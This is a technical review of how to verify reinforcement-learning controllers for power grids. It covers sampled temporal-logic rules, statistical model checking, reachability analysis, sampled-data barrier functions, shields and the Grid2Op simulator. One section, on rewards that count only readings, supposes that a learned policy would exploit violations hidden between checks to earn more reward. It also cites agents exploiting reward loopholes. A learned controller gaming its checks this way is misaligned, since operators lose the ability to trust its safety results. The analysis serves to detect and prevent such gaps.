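For blackouts, the continuous-time rule and the LTL rule are both written **G** ¬blackout, but the first applies at every instant and the second only at the readings. The LTL rule can't be tightened further, since it already forbids every reading that shows a blackout. The guarantee comes entirely from the assumption that every blackout on the grid lasts at least γ, where γ is longer than Δ. Readings are Δ apart, so at least one falls within any blackout and breaks the LTL rule. A run that satisfies the LTL rule therefore contains no blackout.

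Cheng and colleagues state the lemma with the condition γ > κ, but their proof sketch relies on γ > Δ, where Δ is the sampling period. The lemma is correct as stated because they assume κ > Δ for the overload rule, but its condition is stronger than necessary. With their numbers, it requires every blackout to last more than 10 minutes, when more than 5 would be enough for the proof. The time limit for overloads, κ, has no role in a rule about blackouts. Someone who applied the lemma with κ shorter than Δ could get a false guarantee.

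The paper calls the assumption reasonable without giving data on how long blackouts last. Its definition of a blackout also makes the assumption harder to meet, because a consumer is in a blackout only while it receives no power and its demand is above zero. If a supply failure lasts eight minutes but the consumer needs power for only two of them, the blackout lasts two minutes and can fall between readings. Evidence about γ therefore has to cover demand as well as supply.

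In the competition environment, any failure to serve the full demand ends the game immediately, so a simulated blackout is permanent and the assumption holds automatically. A test in such an environment provides no evidence about how long blackouts last on a real grid.

### Which rules need which assumption

The same methods apply to the recovery rule, **G**(disturbance → **F**_[0,T] recovered), which Cheng and colleagues do not consider. Suppose T = 15 minutes and Δ = 5 minutes. If a disturbance begins just after minute 0, it first appears in the reading at minute 5. A deadline three readings later would fall at minute 20, almost five minutes late. The tightened rule allows only two more readings, so recovery must appear by minute 15.

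This works only if a reading shows the disturbance. A short circuit that lasts a tenth of a second will usually fall between readings. The grid could then fail to recover for an hour, and the check would still pass because no reading started the countdown. The overload rule avoids this problem because the overload that starts the countdown is also the condition that has to end. A line that misses the deadline stays overloaded throughout, so the readings show the violation.

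An engineer can give the recovery rule the same form as the overload rule by dropping the trigger and requiring that the grid never stay unrecovered for longer than T. The new rule needs no minimum duration. It implies the recovery rule, because the grid then always reaches a recovered state within T, but it is stricter because it also limits unrecovered periods that no disturbance caused. Alternatively, protection equipment can set a flag at each disturbance and keep it set until the next reading.

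The table below lists the assumptions for each kind of rule. The last row follows from the earlier argument about "always" rules, in which a short lapse in the required condition can also go undetected.

| Kind of rule | Example | What the readings must show | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit on how long a condition lasts | An overload ends within κ | No N overloaded readings in a row | Δ is at most κ |
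| Ban on a condition | No blackout | No reading with a blackout | Every blackout lasts longer than Δ |
| Deadline after a trigger | Recovery within T of a disturbance | Recovery at least one period before the deadline, counted from the reading | Every disturbance lasts longer than Δ |
| Condition that must persist after a trigger | A warning stays on for ten minutes after a fault | The warning at every reading in a window extended by Δ at each end | Every fault, and every lapse in the warning, lasts longer than Δ |

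An engineer can satisfy the first assumption by choosing a short enough sampling period. The others depend on the plant, and a shorter period helps with them only if the events have some minimum length. For the deadline rule, T should be at least 2Δ. Otherwise no reading comes early enough to count, and the check rejects every disturbance it detects.

### The probability of 0.8912

The lemmas apply when the readings satisfy a rule. To find out how often they do, Cheng and colleagues used statistical model checking, which estimates the probability that a random run of a model satisfies a formula. They report that the agent-controlled grid satisfies the tightened overload rule with probability 0.8912, "under a target error rate α=0.001".

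Legay and Delahaye (2010) describe the basic procedure in *Statistical Model Checking*. A computer simulates the system many times and records 1 for each run that satisfies the formula and 0 for each run that does not. The results support a statistical conclusion about the unknown probability p that a run satisfies the formula. The method only needs a system that can be run, so it suits neural networks. *A Review of Validation and Verification of Neural Network-based Policies* (2023) describes a version called deep statistical model checking, in which the trained policy chooses the actions in each simulated run.

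Two of the method's requirements affect what the number means. The system must be purely probabilistic, so every event that the agent does not control needs a probability. Cheng and colleagues used a model of production and consumption for this, so their result depends on how realistic that model is. An adversary that disconnects lines, as in the 2020 competition, would need a fixed random strategy. The formula must also be decidable on a finite run, but **G** covers all future time, so in practice the test covers a limited horizon, such as a day or a week.

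The probability of satisfying the tightened rule is a lower bound on the probability of satisfying the original one, because the overload proof applies to each run separately and shows that every run that satisfies the tightened rule also satisfies the original. If the tightened rule holds with probability 0.8912, the original rule holds with probability at least 0.8912 in the same model. The bound is limited to that model, and a simulator that computes only settled power flows leaves out what happens between its steps.

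Some or all of the 11% of runs that failed may be false alarms, because an overload that stays within the ten-minute limit can still appear in two readings if it lasts, for example, seven minutes. A second check on the same runs could narrow down how many broke the limit. If no line clears and overloads again between two readings, a line that is overloaded at three consecutive five-minute readings has been overloaded for at least ten minutes and has broken the original rule. The share of runs without three such readings is then an upper estimate of the share that obeyed the rule. Cheng and colleagues report only the lower estimate.

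In Legay and Delahaye's survey, the test is between the claims "p is at least θ" and "p is less than θ", for a threshold θ chosen in advance. α is the maximum chance of rejecting the first claim when it is true, which would be a false alarm about the agent. β is the maximum chance of accepting that claim when it is false, which is the dangerous mistake. Cheng and colleagues give neither β nor a threshold. They may instead mean that their estimate has 99.9% confidence, but then they would also need to give a margin of error, and they don't.

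The paper does not give the number of runs either. Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues (2024), in *Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards*, explain how to calculate the number needed from a bound by Okamoto, a special case of Hoeffding's inequality. To estimate a probability to within ±ε, with a chance of at most δ of missing the true value, it is enough to have

k ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

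independent runs. With δ = 0.001, the numerator is about 7.6. A margin of ±0.05 then takes 1,521 runs, ±0.01 takes about 38,000, and ±0.001 takes 3.8 million. With 38,000 runs, the conclusion would be that the original rule holds with a probability of at least 0.8812.

If 0.8912 is the share of runs that passed, there were at least 147 runs, because no smaller number of runs gives a share that rounds to 0.8912. With 147 runs, of which 131 passed, the margin would be ±0.16, and the true probability could be as low as 0.73.

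Budde and colleagues recommend the Clopper-Pearson interval, which calculates its limits directly from the binomial distribution. For a margin of ±0.01 at 95% confidence, it needs at most 9,701 runs, compared with 18,445 for the Okamoto bound. At 99.9% confidence and a true probability near 0.89, it would need fewer than 11,000. However, adding runs until the interval looks narrow enough can make the stated confidence false.

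Many tools have this or a similar fault. Budde and colleagues found that only five of eight tools used a sound method by default when the user fixed the number of runs, and two of ten did when the user fixed the margin of error. Cheng and colleagues do not name their tool, so a reader cannot tell whether its error rate is reliable.

The missing horizon has an even larger effect. If days are independent and 0.8912 is the probability that the agent satisfies the tightened rule for one day, the probability falls to about 0.45 for a week and about 0.03 for 30 days. If 0.8912 instead refers to 30 days, the agent fails the rule on only about one day in 260. The paper also does not specify whether the result covers one line or all of them, and more lines mean more chances to fail.

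The paper also does not name the grid or the learning algorithm, which makes the result hard to reproduce or compare. It reports no result for the blackout rule. It tests no baseline, such as an agent that never acts, so the figure does not show whether learning made the grid safer.

### Later work on learned grid control

Cheng and colleagues planned to relax the assumptions of their analysis and to build shields that engineers can interpret, using a simplified model that covers everything the grid can do. No later paper appears to extend the two lemmas. Recent work has instead focused on predicting each action's effect before the agent takes it.

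*Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation* (Malik, 2026) uses a shield that simulates each proposed action one step ahead. If the simulation predicts a load above 100% on any line, the shield searches a small set of precomputed actions for a replacement. If this always worked, no reading would show an overload. With five-minute steps, every overload would then last less than five minutes, and the ten-minute rule would hold by Cheng and colleagues' lemma.

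Malik describes safety under this shield as an invariant that does not depend on the quality of the policy, but the paper's equations do not support such a strong claim. In the paper's grid model, the next state depends on the current state, the action and a random disturbance, such as a change in demand or the loss of a line. The shield's prediction leaves out the disturbance, so the shield can approve an action that leads to an overload when a line fails.

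The experiments also show that the shield does not prevent every failure. On a 14-node grid without deliberate outages, the shielded agent survived an average of 187.6 steps over 30 episodes, compared with 164.3 for the agent without a shield. Since episodes could last up to 200 steps, at least one shielded episode ended early. Even if all 30 episodes had been free of violations, they would show only that the probability of a violation in one episode is below about 21%, at an error rate of 0.001.

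*Physics Informed Reinforcement Learning with Gibbs Priors for Topology Control* (2026) replaces most of the simulation with a neural network that predicts the risk of overload after each action. The agent uses these predictions to shortlist actions and favour the safer ones. This saves computing time, but the predictions can be wrong, and the method does not enforce a time limit on overloads.

The usual performance measures for these agents cannot replace a timed rule. *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a survey, includes a set of results in which agents trained with PPO, a common algorithm, completed no episodes and survived for only about 5% of the steps, yet overloads occurred in less than 1% of steps. The grid can therefore collapse early even when the share of overloaded steps is low, and that share does not show how long any single overload lasted.

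## Verifying learned controllers between their decisions

The grid study used only true/false readings, so it had to assume that blackouts last long enough to appear in a reading. An engineer who has equations for the plant can calculate what happens during each hold. Reachability analysis computes a set that contains every state the plant can visit. Sampled-data barrier functions restrict the controller to actions that stay safe until the next reading. Both methods can prove safety during the hold, whereas shields for more complicated plants usually depend on simulations.

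### Enclosing every state during the hold

Reachability analysis follows a whole set of states at once. For a neural network that acts every Δ, the calculation repeats four steps:

1. Start with a set that contains every possible state at the current reading, such as a box with a range for each variable.
2. Compute a set that contains every action the network could return for those states.
3. Compute a set that contains every state the plant could pass through during the hold under those actions.
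4. Check that this set does not overlap the unsafe region. If it doesn't, the states possible at the end of the hold become the start of the next round.

Step 3 covers every instant of the hold, so a completed calculation proves the rule in continuous time without a minimum-duration condition. The proof holds only for the chosen starting states and time horizon, and it assumes the equations describe the plant correctly.

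The computed sets are larger than the true ones, and the excess can grow with each round. Suppose the plant follows dx/dt = u, the network returns u = −x, and Δ = 1. Every start between −1 and 1 leads to 0 at the next reading. A method that stores states and actions as separate boxes loses the connection between them, so it combines any x between −1 and 1 with any u in the same range. This gives a range from −2 to 2 after one round and −4 to 4 after the next. Tools limit this growth by recording how the action depends on the state, or by splitting the starting set. With ten equal pieces, the range after one round is only −0.2 to 0.2.

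A yearly competition compares tools for this task. Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, describe the latest edition, in which four tools attempted 12 benchmarks. Three of the tools, CORA, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach, model the hold, and they obtained these results on a selection of the benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Plant variables | Hidden layers | Hold | Horizon | Result |
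|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car keeps a safe distance | 6 | 5 × 20 neurons | 0.1 s | 5 s | all three prove it, in 0.5 to 3.2 s |
| Quadrotor reaches and keeps an altitude | 12 | 3 × 64 | 0.1 s | 5 s | CORA proves it in 33 s, CROWN-Reach in 3,466 s |
| Robot avoids an obstacle and reaches a goal | 4 | 2 × 64 | 0.2 s | 6 s | CORA proves it in 412 s, CROWN-Reach in 135 s |
| Cart balances a pole | 4 | not given | 0.02 s | 10 s | CORA proves it in 227 s for a smaller starting set |
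| Spacecraft limits its speed while docking | 4 | 2 × 256 | 1 s | 40 s | JuliaReach proves it in 7 s for a smaller starting set |

The quadrotor starts with its position and velocity uncertain by 0.4 in each direction, and the network makes 50 decisions in five seconds. CROWN-Reach had to split the starting set into 1,024 parts. JuliaReach was too imprecise to verify the full set, although simulations suggested that the controller was correct throughout it. JuliaReach succeeded only after its user made each range a hundred times smaller.

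The tools can also prove that a controller is unsafe. CORA first simulates random runs. If one breaks the rule, CORA recomputes that run with reachability analysis, because an ordinary simulation contains numerical errors. Three tools found violations in this year's airplane benchmark, where the plant has 12 variables.

The 12 benchmarks, none of which is a power grid, use networks with at most a thousand neurons and five hidden layers. Other tools can analyse larger networks in isolation, but the problem is harder when a network interacts repeatedly with a plant. The robot and docking networks were trained by reinforcement learning, while several others imitate an existing controller.

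Frequent decisions can make a proof harder. The cart's controller acts 500 times in ten seconds, and Sasaki and colleagues suggest that the tools' overestimates grow over so many decisions. They attribute the lack of a proof for the full docking benchmark to its speed limit, which depends nonlinearly on the distance to the other spacecraft.

The benchmark for aircraft collision avoidance exists only in discrete time. It requires two aircraft to be more than 100 feet apart vertically at ten readings, one second apart. A pass does not cover the time between readings, but a short calculation can. At the speeds possible in the benchmark, the aircraft cannot cross the 200-foot danger zone in one second, so consecutive safe readings must be on the same side of the other aircraft. The benchmark also assumes that acceleration is constant within each second and at most a third of gravity, or about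 10.7 feet per second squared. Between readings, the path can therefore bend from a straight line towards the other aircraft by at most 10.7 × 1²/8, or about 1.3 feet. Proving a separation of at least 102 feet at every reading would guarantee more than 100 feet between readings too.

### Barrier functions with a margin for the hold

A barrier function h gives each state a number that is zero or negative if the state is safe and positive if it is not. For a line's load limit, h can be the load minus 100. Breeden, Garg and Panagou (2021), in *Control Barrier Functions in Sampled-Data Systems*, start from the usual condition for a controller that acts continuously:

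ḣ(x, u) ≤ α(−h(x))

Here ḣ(x, u) is the rate at which h changes in state x under action u, and α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. The closer the state is to the limit, the more slowly it may approach.

A controller that meets this condition only at the readings can still cross the limit, because ḣ may increase during the hold. Let a be a bound, zero or higher, on how fast ḣ can increase before the next reading under any allowed action. The least restrictive of Breeden and colleagues' conditions is then

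ḣ(x_k, u_k) ≤ −c·h(x_k)/Δ − aΔ/2,

where the engineer chooses a constant c above 0 and no greater than 1. To see why it works, take any time τ after the reading, up to Δ:

h(t_k + τ) ≤ h(x_k) + τ·ḣ(x_k, u_k) + aτ²/2 ≤ (1 − cτ/Δ)·h(x_k) − aτ(Δ − τ)/2.

If the reading is safe, h(x_k) is at most zero, so neither term on the right is positive. The plant stays safe throughout the hold, and the next reading is safe too. The same argument then applies to every later hold.

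Suppose a line's load is 95%, Δ = 5 minutes, c = 1, and the load's rate of change can increase by at most a = 0.2 percentage points per minute in each minute. The condition allows an action only if the load is then rising by at most 5/5 − 0.5 = 0.5 points per minute. In the worst case, the load gains 2.5 points from this initial rate and another 2.5 from the acceleration, reaching 100% at the next reading. Without the term aΔ/2, the condition would allow an initial rate of 1 point per minute, and the load could reach 102.5%.

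If a reading is 97.5% or higher, the load must not be rising at that moment. This buffer has width aΔ²/(2c), so it grows with the square of the sampling period and is only 0.1 percentage points at Δ = 1 minute. The earlier margin LΔ grows in proportion to Δ, but it requires no bound on acceleration. Neither margin covers a load that jumps when the controller switches a line.

Breeden and colleagues compared buffer widths for a simulated vehicle steering around an obstacle of radius 10:

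| Condition | Δ = 0.1 | Δ = 0.01 | Δ = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier condition, with an exponential error bound | 1.2 × 10⁴² | 420 | 0.010 |
| Improved condition, with a linear error bound | 0.54 | 0.054 | 0.0054 |
| Condition with the term aΔ/2 | 0.013 | 0.00013 | 0.0000013 |

At Δ = 0.1, the earlier condition made the vehicle turn away from its target. In another test, the vehicle had to pass through a corridor 0.3 units wide and succeeded only with the condition in the last row.

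In these simulations, a simple controller that ignored the obstacle proposed each action, and an optimiser replaced it with the closest action that met the condition. A learned policy could propose the actions instead. Either way, at least one available action must always meet the condition. At the limit, that action must make h fall at a rate of at least aΔ/2, which is 0.5 points per minute in the line example. If the available actions are too weak, the engineer needs a shorter sampling period or a smaller safe region.

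Other researchers have adapted the idea to different plants. *Sampling-Aware Control Barrier Functions for Safety-Critical and Finite-Time Constrained Control* also uses a second-order expansion and covers limits on quantities that an action affects only indirectly, as when a force changes a vehicle's speed before its position. *Zero-Order Control Barrier Functions for Sampled-Data Systems* (2024) limits the change in h from one reading to the next and adds a buffer for the hold. *Safe Payload Transfer with Ship-Mounted Cranes* (2025) extends this method to moving obstacles and uncertain plants. *Adversarial Robustness for Matrix Control Barrier Functions in Sampled-Data Systems* (2026) bounds the error during the hold for groups of cooperating machines.

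Some work on learned controllers has no such margin. *Temporal Logic Guided Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Control Barrier Functions* (Li and Belta, 2019) corrects a policy's actions with the continuous-time condition, without a term for the sampling period. A weaker guarantee may still be possible. *Sample-and-Hold Safety with Control Barrier Functions* (2023) proves that the state stays within a slightly larger set if the errors caused by the hold are small enough, and that frequent sampling keeps them small. An engineer could therefore make the controller enforce a slightly stricter limit than the real one.

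Some methods construct the barrier function from data when the plant's equations are unknown. The survey *Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems* (2026) describes several, including some that need only samples on a grid and a Lipschitz bound. These methods model the plant in discrete time, so their guarantees cover only the time steps, not the motion between them.

Yun and colleagues build a barrier condition into the policy. They first train a backup policy to bring the plant quickly into a small region where a simple controller can keep it safe forever. They then add a final layer to the main policy. At each reading, this layer simulates the backup policy and moves the proposed action to the nearest one that keeps a safe return possible. The guarantee comes from this layer, so it doesn't depend on the size of the main policy's network.

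They tested the method on a simulated quadrotor with ten state variables. The quadrotor was rewarded for following a loop that rises to 3.5 metres, but the safety rule set a ceiling of 3 metres. With the layer, all 10,000 test episodes were safe, and each decision took 0.62 milliseconds. Without it, a policy trained with a large penalty for violations was safe in 99.9% of episodes, and one trained with a small penalty was safe in 47.3%. These percentages describe safety at the readings, and the guarantee extends to the hold between them only under the conditions mentioned earlier.

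### Shields computed from simulations

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2018) introduced shields for reinforcement learning. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Guarantees Satisfying Temporal Logic Specifications* (Krasowski, Akella and colleagues, 2022) explains that this method computes a shield from LTL rules and filters out unsafe actions from a discrete set. As with any shield built from LTL rules, the guarantee applies only at the times when readings are taken.

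Brorholt, Jensen and colleagues (2023), in *Shielded Reinforcement Learning for Hybrid Systems*, compute shields for plants that combine differential equations, sudden jumps and chance. Their main example is a ball that a player must keep bouncing. Every 0.1 seconds the player decides whether to hit the ball, which is possible only when it is at least 4 metres up. The ball is dead once it lies almost still on the ground. They compute the shield as follows:

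1. Divide the possible heights and velocities into small cells.
2. For each cell and action, simulate the next 0.1 seconds from several evenly spaced states in the cell, and record the cells where the runs end.
3. Mark every cell that contains an unsafe state. Then mark any cell in which every action can lead to a marked cell, and repeat until nothing changes.
4. In each remaining cell, allow only the actions that never led to a marked cell.

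This took 19 minutes with 3.6 million cells and 16 starting states in each. When Brorholt and colleagues replaced the simulations in step 2 with JuliaReach, which encloses all possible end states, it took 41 hours, even though the equations for the ball's flight are simple.

The faster shield is not proven safe, because simulating from 16 states in a cell can miss a transition from another state in that cell. Brorholt and colleagues therefore tested it with an agent that chose randomly among the allowed actions. They found no violation in a million episodes, which shows with 99% confidence that fewer than about five episodes in a million are unsafe. With the same test, they did find a violation for a shield with larger cells and only four starting states in each.

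A shield can pass the test even when the simulations have missed some transitions. For a voltage converter with large cells, a shield based on two starting values per variable passed. With three or four values, the simulations found more transitions, and the algorithm classified every action from the converter's initial state as unsafe. The first shield may still have been safe in practice, since large cells can exaggerate the danger, but the algorithm would not have produced it if the simulations had found every transition.

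Between decisions, the shield guarantees even less. Brorholt and colleagues define a run as safe if the states at the decision times are safe. The simulator computes the motion during the hold, but the algorithm records only the state at the end. Using JuliaReach in step 2 makes the transitions rigorous without changing this definition. Ignoring the states between decisions hardly matters for the ball, because a dead ball stays dead and the next reading will show it. But the converter must keep its output within 0.5 volts of 15 volts, and its voltage could leave this band and return undetected before the next decision.

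An engineer can extend the check to the hold between decisions by adding a flag to the model that switches on at any violation and never switches off. The flag is still on at the next reading, even if the voltage has returned to normal. *Uppaal Coshy* (Brorholt, Høeg-Petersen and colleagues, 2025) presents a newer tool that accepts rules of this form, such as "the model never enters its error state". The tool still finds transitions by simulation, so the flag extends the sampled guarantee to the hold but doesn't make that guarantee a proof.

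Uppaal Coshy computed a shield with 1.43 million cells for the ball in 218 seconds, then compressed it to 2,972 regions without changing the allowed actions. The compressed shield is small enough for a simple onboard computer. However, each additional state variable still multiplies the number of cells. At 100 divisions per variable, three variables need a million cells and six need a trillion, so a detailed grid model is too large for this method.

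### Rewards that count only the readings

Reinforcement learning usually adds up rewards for the state and action at each reading. Two behaviours with the same readings and actions therefore earn the same total, even if only one of them breaks the safety rule during the hold, so training does not favour the safe one. If breaking the rule during a hold allows more rewarding actions, training favours the unsafe behaviour.

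Suppose a policy controls the resting point u of a weight on a spring, and the weight takes exactly Δ to complete one swing. The weight starts at rest at position 0, and the policy returns u = 1 at every reading. Its position is then

x(t) = 1 − cos(2πt/Δ).

The weight rises to 2 in the middle of every hold and is back at rest at 0 for every reading. If the limit is 1.5, the weight exceeds it in every hold, but every reading passes the check. If the reward increases with u and includes a huge penalty for any reading above 1.5, training pushes u higher without triggering the penalty.

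Because the policy and the check share a clock, every violation can fall between readings. If a one-minute overload instead occurred at a random time in each five-minute period, each reading would have about a one in five chance of falling during an overload, and 20 readings would miss them all only about 1% of the time. In the spring example, no number of readings or simulated runs on the policy's clock would reveal the problem.

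The prediction that learned policies will behave this way is inferred from how the reward works, not from experiments. The exact match between the swing and the sampling period is artificial, and many plants move too slowly to leave and re-enter the safe region within one hold. Still, related evidence makes the concern plausible. Li and Belta note that learning agents often exploit loopholes in their rewards. In Brorholt and colleagues' experiments, larger penalties for violations made policies safer but did not guarantee safety.

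An engineer can remove the incentive by basing the penalty on the worst value the simulator computes during each hold. For testing, a separate monitor can read the plant at random times between the policy's decisions. In the spring example, such a reading would have a one-in-three chance of showing a position above 1.5.

### Running the controller on a faster clock

The sampling period is part of the system that a proof describes, and changing it changes which states the policy encounters and how long each action lasts. A controller that is safe with a decision every five minutes may therefore be less safe with a decision every minute.

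In the competition's single-pendulum benchmark, the pendulum starts 1 to 1.175 radians from upright, and its angle must be between 0 and 1 radian from half a second to one second after the start. With a decision every 0.05 seconds, CORA, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach all prove that the network satisfies this rule. The fourth tool, immrax, models the network as updating its action continuously. Under this assumption, a simulated pendulum reaches the permitted range too late, so the same network breaks the rule. Sasaki and colleagues also name the attitude-control benchmark as one where continuous feedback changes the outcome, but that evidence is unclear because their table lists a failure for immrax and their text describes a successful proof.

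Sampling more often can expose a policy's mistakes at states that slower sampling skipped. Suppose dx/dt = u, and the policy must bring x from 2 down to 0 within three minutes. It correctly returns −1 except between 0.4 and 0.6, where it had no training and returns +1. With a sampling period of Δ = 1 minute, the readings are 2, 1 and 0, and the policy succeeds. With Δ = 0.5, the readings are 2, 1.5, 1 and 0.5. The policy then returns +1, and x moves back and forth between 0.5 and 1 forever.

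If a policy counts readings, its waiting time depends on the sampling interval Δ. For example, if it reconnects a line two readings after a fault, the line has ten minutes to cool when Δ is 5 minutes but only two when Δ is 1 minute.

Shields have a similar weakness. A shield built for decisions every 0.1 seconds allows an action if holding it for the full 0.1 seconds ends in a safe cell. After 0.05 seconds, the plant may be in a cell where no action is safe for another 0.1 seconds, even though continuing the current action for the remaining 0.05 seconds is safe. A controller that consults the shield at that point finds no allowed action. When Brorholt and colleagues let the time between the player's decisions vary randomly from 0.05 to 0.1 seconds, Uppaal Coshy produced a slightly different shield.

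Breeden and colleagues' barrier condition still works when the controller samples more often. Shortening the sampling period Δ makes −c·h(x_k)/Δ larger and aΔ/2 smaller, so any action that meets the condition for the longer period also meets it for the shorter one. If the condition has a solution in every safe state and the controller applies it at every new reading, the guarantee holds on any path the policy produces.

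An engineer can check a policy more often without invalidating an existing proof by adding readings for a monitor and keeping the policy's decision times unchanged.

### Retraining and existing proofs

A reachability proof applies to one set of network weights. Even a small update can change the network's action for some state in the starting set, so the engineer has to repeat the proof after every round of training. For the quadrotor, this would take CORA about half a minute if the new network were equally easy to analyse. A policy that keeps learning during operation would need a new proof before each update takes effect.

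Krasowski and colleagues include this repetition in their training procedure. They first test an existing controller while adding random changes to its actions, up to a fixed size. They then train a policy to choose changes of at most that size and repeat the test on the trained policy. The second test is necessary because a policy chooses its changes systematically, so the results for random changes may not apply to it. If N independent runs all satisfy the rule, then at least a fraction 1 − ε of all runs satisfy it with confidence 1 − (1 − ε)^N. For example, 688 successful runs give 99.9% confidence that at least 99% of runs satisfy the rule. Their model moves in discrete steps, so this result does not cover the hold.

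When a safety layer or shield provides the guarantee, retraining the policy behind it leaves the proof valid. Yun and colleagues' theorem holds for any main policy, even an untrained one, but it depends on the backup policy. If an engineer retrains the backup policy, the set of states from which it can recover may change, so the engineer must confirm that the plant still starts inside that set.

The layer has to stay in place after training. When Yun and colleagues removed it from the quadrotor's trained policy, the share of safe episodes fell from 100% to zero. When they trained a policy without the layer and added it afterwards, all episodes were safe, but the quadrotor followed its path 41 to 45% less accurately. Brorholt and colleagues found a similar effect in a cruise-control task, where an agent trained with the shield had 39% lower costs than one given it only after training.

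Training can also make a network easier to verify. For the robot benchmark, the competition's organisers provided a second network, trained on whole sets of uncertain states instead of single points. CORA verified it in 2.3 seconds, compared with 412 seconds for the standard network, and JuliaReach could verify only the set-trained network. Such training does not guarantee safety, however. In the double-pendulum benchmark, CORA, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach all showed that the controller labelled "more robust" violated its rule, which set stricter limits than the rule for the less robust controller.

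## Grid simulations and the events their time step leaves out

Reachability analysis and barrier functions need equations for the plant's motion during each hold. Much of the research on learned topology control uses Grid2Op, a simulator that does not calculate this motion. Grid2Op is open-source software from the French grid operator RTE, used mainly to run the Learning to Run a Power Network competitions. It computes one steady state of the grid per step, and a step usually represents five minutes.

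### How agents train and score

An episode covers a period such as a week or a month. Time series fix in advance how much each consumer uses and how much each generator would produce if the lines had no limits. At each step, the agent can by default rearrange the connections in one substation and switch one line, and it may also be able to change generator output. Planned maintenance takes lines out of service, and in harder versions an "opponent" disconnects lines without warning.

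*HUGO* (2024), which presents one such agent, describes how the 2022 competition scored agents. An agent that never acts scores 0, one that fails sooner than that can score as low as −100, and the maximum of 100 requires surviving while keeping energy losses and operating costs low. Training rewards are often similar. *RL2Grid* (Marchesini, Donnot and colleagues, 2025) adds up three terms at each step, for survival, spare line capacity and costs. Neither the competition score nor this reward includes a time limit on overloads like the one in the overload rule.

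### What happens in one step

The Grid2Op documentation describes the order of events after the agent chooses an action:

1. The simulator loads the next production and consumption values.
2. It adjusts the generators and storage units to fit the action. If they cannot physically comply, the episode ends.
3. A solver calculates the power flow, meaning the voltages and currents at which production equals consumption plus losses. If the solver finds no solution, the episode ends.
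4. The simulator compares the current in each line with its limit. It disconnects lines that are far above the limit or have been above it for too long, and then returns to the power-flow calculation.
5. When no more lines need to be disconnected, it updates its counters and gives the agent the new state.

The solver normally uses the full alternating-current equations, but users can choose a faster, less accurate approximation. Neither version includes time. Disconnecting one line may push others far above their limits, so the simulator may repeat steps 3 and 4 several times. A chain of failures that would take seconds or minutes on a real grid therefore takes no simulated time.

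### The overload rule as a counter

For each line, Grid2Op counts the consecutive steps with an overload. According to Grid2Op's *Parameters* page, the default setting allows two such steps. The simulator disconnects the line if the overload is still there at the next step, and the line then stays out of service for ten steps. For example:

| Minute | Calculated load | What the simulator does | Counter shown to the agent |
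|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 97% | nothing | 0 |
| 5 | 104% | counts an overloaded step | 1 |
| 10 | 105% | counts another | 2 |
| 15 | 106% | disconnects the line and recalculates | 0 |

The agent never sees three overloaded readings in a row, because the line no longer carries current when the simulator reports the state at minute 15. Translated literally into LTL, the ten-minute limit requires a clear reading at most two steps after an overloaded one. Every Grid2Op run with the default settings satisfies this formula, so checking it there provides no information about the policy being tested.

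The tightened rule from Cheng and colleagues forbids two overloaded readings in a row, so a run breaks it exactly when some line's counter reaches 2. To find runs in which an overload outlasted the allowance, the engineer has to look for automatic disconnections, not three overloaded readings. *Learning Topology Actions for Power Grid Control* (2025) names cascades that begin with these disconnections as a common cause of failed episodes.

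Researchers convert the allowance into minutes differently. The competition papers discussed earlier give the agent 10 minutes, while *Action Set Based Policy Optimization for Safe Power Grid Management* (2021) gives it three steps, or 15 minutes. On a real line, an unbroken overload would have lasted between 10 and 15 minutes by the third overloaded reading, depending on how long before the first one it began. The simulator counts only steps, so it can't be used to determine which figure is right.

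### The blackout rule as the end of the game

Under the default settings, an episode ends early if a consumer or generator loses its connection, if the grid splits into separate parts, or if the power-flow equations have no solution. An agent that reaches the end of the episode has therefore satisfied **G** ¬blackout at every step. The converse does not hold, because an episode can also end without any consumer losing power if the agent requests a change that the generators cannot make.

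Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of Grid2Op* reports that since version 1.11.0, users can let an episode continue after the agent disconnects a consumer or generator. The option is off by default. With it on, an agent can cut off a city and still finish the episode. Survival then doesn't show that every consumer stayed connected, so the engineer has to check every consumer's connection at every step.

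A missing power-flow solution may correspond to a voltage collapse, in which voltages fall until the grid can no longer supply its load, or it may mean only that the numerical method failed. The simulator does not calculate how voltages would fall during a collapse or how long that would take.

### No signal between the steps

Sampling theorems relate a continuous signal to its readings. Grid2Op produces readings but no continuous signal, so the theorems don't apply. Even if a policy passes every check in the simulator, the result doesn't show whether power swings, voltage collapse or relay action would occur during a step.

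An engineer could create a signal by holding each calculated state constant until the next step. Two overloaded readings would then represent exactly ten minutes of overload, and even the literal translation would be sound for that signal. This would not establish that the translation is sound for a power grid.

Alternatively, the engineer could treat the calculated states as predictions of what a real grid's sensors would read every five minutes. Cheng and colleagues' overload lemma would apply to the real grid if those predictions were correct, which is plausible when an overload builds gradually as demand rises but less so after the policy switches a line.

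*Power Grid Topology Control* (Han, Xu and Hill, 2026) describes line switching as a significant disturbance that can make a grid unstable. The state jumps at the moment of switching, then moves towards a new steady state, which it reaches only if the grid is stable. A power-flow calculation finds this steady state but does not show whether the grid would reach it. If a change requires several switching operations, the intermediate topologies may also violate limits that the initial and final topologies satisfy.

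Conventional transmission grids usually stay stable if operators give the grid time to settle between switching operations, and five minutes should often be enough. But Han and colleagues explain that the power electronics connecting wind farms, solar plants and batteries widen the range of possible instabilities, which can develop over a few milliseconds to tens of seconds. Control equipment also responds within the simulation's time step. Static VAR compensators, which regulate voltage, take 20 to 40 milliseconds, and transformers that adjust their voltage ratio take 3 to 10 seconds.

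Suppose a switching action raises a line's settled load from 80% to 90% of its limit, but the load swings up to 125% for a second on the way. Grid2Op doesn't simulate transients, so it reports 80% and then 90%. On a real grid, a fast relay set to 120% might disconnect the line during the swing. If it did, sensor readings taken every five minutes would miss the swing, but the next one would show the line out of service. In the simulation the line stays in service, so all later readings may be wrong.

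The Grid2Op documentation states that the software focuses on decisions a human operator could make, at intervals of about a minute, and is not meant to simulate fast automatic control. The overload counter imitates overcurrent relays for solvers that cannot simulate them. Protection against abnormal voltages is planned but not yet implemented.

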